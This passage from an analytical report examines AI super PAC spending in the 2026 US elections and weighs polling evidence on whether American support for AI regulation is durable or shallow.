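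Super PAC spending was more directly about AI regulation. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on this election cycle, most of it before November, as Sataua reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). The money came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, while Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

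In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) describes the AI super PACs' largest fight, the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's safety law for AI developers, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result can't show whether voters wanted less regulation.

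In South Carolina's Senate race, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham, who lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Public First called the election results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Stan notes that most Republicans in the closest races lost, regardless of which network supported them. If voters had mainly been punishing candidates for opposing regulation, the Republicans Public First backed should have done noticeably better. A stronger test would compare each candidate's result with those of similar candidates from the same party who received no AI money.

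Some accounts combine AI with cryptocurrency. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by the two industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. Crypto groups spent $170 million, about two-thirds of the $250 million, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). The losses are therefore weak evidence about AI in particular, though they suggest that large sums could not protect candidates in a bad year for their party.

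### Whether a campaign could change people's minds

Sceptics argue that opinion on AI regulation is shallow and would shift if opponents of regulation campaigned hard. People who rank AI well below prices have little reason to learn about it, and some poll respondents had no opinion before they were asked. California's SB 1047 had far less support in a poll that gave only the opponents' arguments than in other polls at about the same time.

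Opinion also becomes less clear when pollsters ask who should act. In Fox News's May 2026 poll, 51% of voters thought the federal government should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, and slightly more (54%) said so of the technology industry. Respondents could choose both, but these answers don't show a clear demand for government control. Voters were also split on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries (51%) or act independently (49%). Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans chose independence. A campaign that appealed to party loyalty could probably change many people's minds on such questions.

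The main reply is that support for regulation has lasted for years and across many kinds of question. Most Americans favoured a federal agency for AI in 2023. In 2024, a majority of likely voters in California supported SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in a poll that one of its critics had helped to write. In 2025, most Americans favoured mandatory tests for some AI systems after reading arguments on both sides. When Fox News asked voters in May 2026 what regulation should prioritise, 80% chose protecting the public and 19% chose promoting innovation. It had found a similar split five months earlier, when the alternative was competition with China.

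Toscano and Stone found strong support for penalising AI companies for harms, as did an Institute for Family Studies poll in September 2025. Both polls came from a sponsor with a position on the issue, but they used different polling companies, samples and questions, so a single badly worded question can't explain why their results agree.

Poll totals can stay steady while individual people keep changing their minds. But if most people were choosing at random between two positions, the split would be close to even, so a majority of 80% to 19% must come mostly from people who lean towards caution, even if they have never thought about a particular bill. Their caution may come more from distrust of large companies or new technology than from views about AI itself. It could still last, because they would bring the same distrust to the next question about AI.

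The 2026 campaign was only a partial test of the sceptics' prediction. Leading the Future began with around $100 million and had just over $20 million left at the end, yet support for more regulation rose in Navigator's polls during the campaign. However, the network was trying to elect candidates rather than turn the public against regulation, and most of its general-election money went to safe seats. Voters have not yet seen a long national campaign against a specific AI bill, with advertisements about lost jobs, higher prices or China.

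There is therefore stronger evidence that Americans want caution than that they are committed to any particular law, and weaker evidence still that they vote on AI regulation, as distinct from data centres. Congressional staff also seem to have doubted that AI would matter much to voters. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior staff, 6% put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, while 93% included inflation. The staff may have underestimated how much data centres would matter by then, but members of Congress who ignored the safety of AI models had little reason, before or after the election, to think they would lose their seats over it.
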